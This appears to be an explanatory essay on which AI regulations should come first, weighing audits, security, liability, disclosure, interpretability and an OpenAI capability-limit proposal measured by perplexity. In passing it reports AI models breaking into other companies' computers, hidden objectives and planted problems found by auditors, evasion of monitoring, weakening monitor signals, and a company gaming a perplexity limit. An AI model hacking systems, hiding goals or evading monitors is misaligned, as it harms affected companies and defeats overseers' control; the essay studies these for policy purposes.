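An agency can gradually come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be especially exposed to it because they would work beside a company's staff every day, rely on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a job there. American bank regulators, who also station examiners inside the largest banks, move senior examiners between banks every few years for this reason. An AI regulator could also rotate its evaluators and make them wait before joining a company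 they had assessed.

Private verifiers have a different weakness, because the developers they check choose and pay them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers." Competition can improve quality if customers want quality, but developers may want an easy pass, as Gujarat's factories did. The July bill required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence. These reports could reveal a problem but wouldn't change who chooses and pays the verifiers.

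Politicians could also misuse the power to block models by threatening a company they dislike or sparing one that supports them. The July FRONTIER Act had useful protections against this. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding of danger. The company could ask for a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, about 7% of daily revenue for the company with $50 billion in annual revenue, and willful violations would be a crime.

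The bill also made this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ended informal vetoes on those grounds, but no other federal official could have acted if the Commerce Secretary refused. Such a refusal would do less damage if other officials could still enforce the rest of the law. The July bill let state attorneys general sue over breaches of its reporting and audit duties. As long as Congress leaves the state laws in place, California, New York and Illinois can also enforce their own laws against a company that has persuaded federal officials not to act.

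## Which of the five should come first?

Outside testing and auditing have the best claim to come first, because courts, insurers and security officials all need the information they produce. Basic security has to start at the same time, since every outsider with deep access to a model adds to the risk of theft. Disclosure that an AI is not human is easier to enact, and liability law already exists, but neither helps officials identify dangerous models. Interpretability research needs funding now, long before anyone can write a strict rule about it.

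The order matters even though a legislature can pass several rules at once. Agencies have limited budgets and few specialists to hire, so some rules will be enforced effectively years before others.

### When lawsuits are enough

Courts handle some risks better than regulators do. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine which risks those are: who knows more about the risk, whether the company responsible could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

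Liability has the advantage when a company understands its own risks better than officials do, because the company can then choose the right precautions. AI developers usually know far more about their models than any regulator does, but they understand their models less well than a factory owner understands a boiler. OpenAI, for example, underestimated a model that later attacked Hugging Face.

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes, or expects never to be sued, will take too little care, and both problems call for regulation. A frontier developer could pay for a hospital's deleted records but not for a trillion-dollar disaster. It might also avoid a lawsuit over a smaller harm if the victim never learns whose model caused it.

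Administrative cost depends on how many companies a rule covers. Courts get involved only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies too. Inspecting every business that uses AI would be very expensive, but inspecting the five or so companies that train frontier models would not.

Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to control ordinary accidents mainly through lawsuits and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. By that reasoning, lawsuits should be the main way to control harm from bad advice that a company's chatbot gives a customer, and regulators should concentrate on the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

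The two systems also work well together, according to a mathematical model in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Regulators don't know how risky each company is, and lawsuits don't reach every harm. A law might require every developer to spend $5 million on testing an agent before release. That may be about right for most agents, but too little for one that its developer knows hospitals will run unsupervised. The threat of lawsuits gives that developer a reason to spend more. A careless developer that expects nobody to trace the damage would still have to spend the $5 million.

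### Can anyone carry the rule out?

Shavell's factors help a legislature choose between kinds of rule, but a regulator must still be able to write a workable one. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask whether a rule is technically feasible (engineers agree on a way to comply) and institutionally feasible (the government has the capacity to run it). A rule can pass both tests and still fail if it doesn't reduce the harm that prompted it or if it undermines another goal the public cares about.

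Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. In 2023, students at MIT spent an hour with chatbots that suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The exercise encouraged calls to restrict large models. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia, and thought that inspecting the laboratories that don't screen orders might prevent more harm than restricting chatbots. Their argument was stronger when models mostly repeated what people could look up. Inspecting laboratories would not contain a model like Astra, which can find unknown security flaws by itself.

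Their questions still help identify weak rules. A notice that a companion app is an AI is feasible in both senses, but it is a poor match for emotional dependence, because users already know they are talking to an AI. A duty to explain every output suits its goal better but is harder to carry out. Guha and colleagues point out that advanced systems are hard to explain with current methods, that experts disagree about which methods are sound, and that requiring explanations may make a system less accurate.

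The table applies both sets of questions to the five priorities as they stood in December 2026.

| Priority | Harm it addresses | When it acts | Readiness | Legal status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Hidden objectives and other behavior that ordinary tests miss | Before release | Useful tools, but no agreed standard for passing | No general duty to understand a model | Nobody can define what counts as enough understanding |
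| Security | Theft of weights; break-ins by models under test | From training onward | Good methods against criminals, unproven against leading states | Mostly published promises in the US; firmer goals in Europe's code | Strict rules would rule out open models |
| Evaluations and audits | Release of dangerous models; false safety claims | Before and after release | Tests can show danger but not safety; auditors are scarce | Testing duty in Europe; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Companies usually choose and pay their auditors |
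| Liability | Harm to a victim who can identify and sue the company | After harm | Courts are ready, but have decided little about AI | Ordinary law applies; Europe's new product rules start on December 9 | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
| Human-likeness disclosure | Deception about who is speaking | During use | Ready now | In force in Europe; twelve states have companion laws | It does little against manipulation or attachment |

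Lawmakers have moved fastest on disclosure, which is the easiest rule to carry out but would do nothing to stop someone from stealing a model or launching a cyberattack. A strict interpretability rule would address a much deeper problem, but officials couldn't apply it. Security and outside testing both address severe harms, and companies could comply with useful versions of either requirement today.

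### What experts would choose

Experts rate outside scrutiny highly in surveys, but they also rate several other measures highly, and the main surveys did not include a ranking of Klein's five priorities. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures that developers could take would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Eight measures stood out. The table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed across the four risks.

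| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of a model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and other internal governance | 59–79% |
| Filtering a model's inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
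| Limits, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51–78% |

The differences between the top few mean little. A figure of 70% from a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose people for their prominence. About 41% worked in academia, 40% at nonprofits and 8% in industry. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for outside audits in 2023.

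The survey's list of options also limited the answers. Liability was not on it, because the survey covered only steps that developers take themselves. Researchers' access to a model's internals was an option but did not reach the top eight. The answers also rest on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. This assumption matters most for audits. The law required Gujarat's factories to hire auditors, but the audits were nearly worthless until the rules for choosing and paying the auditors changed.

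A survey can't show which measure experts would put first if they can approve all of them. In a 2023 survey, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society considered 50 statements about what leading developers should do, and on average they agreed with all 50. 98% supported outside audits, but several other measures had the same level of support.

A Policy Delphi questions a panel of experts over several rounds, mainly to find out where they disagree. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on European AI policy, run in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and at most three came from business. The panelists broadly agreed that whether Europe's AI law stays useful will depend more on enforcement than on its scope or technical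 details. That favors rules that an agency can enforce, even if they are less ambitious.

The panelists' greatest concern for democratic societies was the concentration of power, which 55% of them selected. None of Klein's five priorities addresses it directly, and expensive compliance rules could make it worse by driving out small companies.

Klein's list also leaves out incident reporting, which did best in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. Guha and colleagues, who are generally wary of heavy regulation, recommend it too, because it requires little technical skill from the government and would show officials which risks are real. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on it, so improving it mostly means widening the definition of an incident.

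### How the five depend on one another

A hospital that bought an AI agent to manage its patient records would rely on most of the five priorities at once. Before the sale, testers would try to make the agent delete or leak records. To look for hidden problems, they would want its training data and activations. The developer can share these safely only if its security would stop someone from copying the weights. An auditor would then check that the tests took place and used the same model the hospital would receive.

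If the agent later deleted records anyway, a court would have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The test logs and audit report would be some of the best evidence for either side. An insurer would want the same documents before the sale so that it could tell which developers were careless and charge them more.

Some of these priorities depend on each other. Auditors need good security, and officials need evaluations to know which models require the strictest protection. Courts need test results, but the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage a company from running the test. A legislature therefore has to work on the priorities together. It can require a basic level of security for every frontier model, make testing compulsory, and tighten both requirements as the results come in.

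Security has a claim to come first because nobody can recall model weights once a criminal group has copied them, whereas a regulator can order a bad audit repeated. Officials can also set a minimum security standard without test results by applying RAND's level 3 to every closed model above a computing threshold. But guarding the weights would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, and a well-guarded model can still harm the people who use it.

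The argument for starting with liability is that it covers harms nobody predicted and needs no new agency. In one sense it has already come first, since families are suing OpenAI under ordinary law. The most useful early reform would be a narrow law that lets victims of an AI break-in recover purely financial losses and requires the developer to show that it was careful. This would help a company like Hugging Face even before auditors agree on standards.

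Supporters of disclosure can argue that it is cheap and ready to enact, and that an agency could learn to inspect AI companies by enforcing a simple rule. Those are good reasons to enact it early, but they don't justify assigning it specialists who could be testing frontier models.

Klein was right that auditors would do better if they understood the systems, and interpretability research takes years, so governments should fund it before they need the results. But audits don't have to wait for that research, because the blind tests showed that auditors with good access can find planted problems without a complete theory of how a model works.

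### Institutions before rules

Ball, who proposed the safe harbor for certified developers, thinks asking which rule should come first misses a larger problem. He thinks a system of AI governance, like a constitution, should set out how people will solve problems as they arise, because nobody can list the problems in advance. He gives the example of rules triggered by a model's size or training cost, several of which would have missed the first reasoning models because those models owed much of their ability to later training. He prefers rules that apply to companies and cover all their models and practices. He wants several private bodies to compete at writing these rules and checking compliance, because he doubts a central regulator could adapt quickly enough.

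Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, also wants private regulators, but with a stronger role for government. She sees two deficits in current law. Private companies decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision she thinks elected governments should make, and the science needed to write detailed technical rules is not established. Under her proposal, the government would set the outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would turn that goal into tests and requirements, and each developer would choose its regulator. A regulator would keep its license only if its methods continued to achieve the outcome.

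This would address the Illinois law's main defect, which is that auditors have no standard for judging a framework too weak. It works best when officials can measure the outcome, as they can with accidents involving self-driving cars. For biological weapons, they would have to measure a small change in the chance of a rare event, and a lenient regulator could keep its license for years before anything went wrong. Developers would have good reason to choose that regulator. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

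Her other proposal is simpler and could precede all five priorities. Before deploying a frontier model in a country, a developer would have to register it and confidentially tell the government about the model's size, training data, testing and known risks. The model would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, so they would check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. Officials could then stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

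Registration would give regulators the list of models that every other rule depends on. But it applies to deployment, so it would not have included the research model behind the Hugging Face breach unless the law also covered internal use.

### Is existing law enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology." They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give existing institutions time to adapt. They would rather strengthen society's defenses against misuse than restrict the models.

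Guha and colleagues give this view some practical support. At least eight federal agencies already have powers over AI, and a new super-regulator would have to divide the work with them while competing for the same scarce experts. The researchers also warn that established companies may welcome a licensing system that only they can afford to comply with. They advise lawmakers to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI or reveals a gap in some other law.

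Hadfield argues that ordinary legal methods won't be enough. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so regulating one product at a time leaves the model itself unexamined. Nobody can fully explain how the model works, and most of what is known stays inside a few companies. Regulators can't buy a closed frontier model and take it apart the way they can buy a car and crash-test it.

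The events of 2026 suggest that each side is right about different cases. Existing law can deal with a bank that unfairly refuses a loan or a seller who lies about a product, whether or not they used AI. But it dealt badly with models that broke into other companies' computers, and those break-ins exposed gaps in hacking law and negligence law. The case for new rules is therefore stronger for frontier developers than for the businesses that use their models.

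### A limit on how capable models become

All five priorities would let companies keep building more capable models. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limiting how capable those models become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants its rivals to adopt the same limits because caution is costly for a company acting alone, and it says its own pause in September was costly.

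The proposal depends on a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. Take a test passage of N words, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. Then

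loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below an agreed number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, offers to collaborate on shared measures, and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped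 GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Companies under such a limit would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misbehavior. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives the word "zebra" a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from an honest change in training methods.

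Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it would give more time and create a standard that companies could improve. They worry more about discoveries that accumulate unused while it is in force, because capabilities could jump if the limit ended or a rival stole those discoveries. They would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining methods, which would be much harder to enforce than a numerical limit.

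Kaplan would also measure overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of the development work and people's ability to monitor models deserve at least as much attention as performance.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggested tying the first limit to people's ability to keep monitoring the models. The UK AI Security Institute has already found that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, so the first limit may be needed soon.

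If companies train dangerous models faster than anyone can examine them, better tests won't help much, so the list's defenders can't simply reply that testing and auditing come first. But a limit based on perplexity or overall capability would also need outsiders to read the training data, rerun the measurements and look for cheating. A government without those people could still stop all of the largest training runs. That would take much less measurement, but it would stop the safe runs too.
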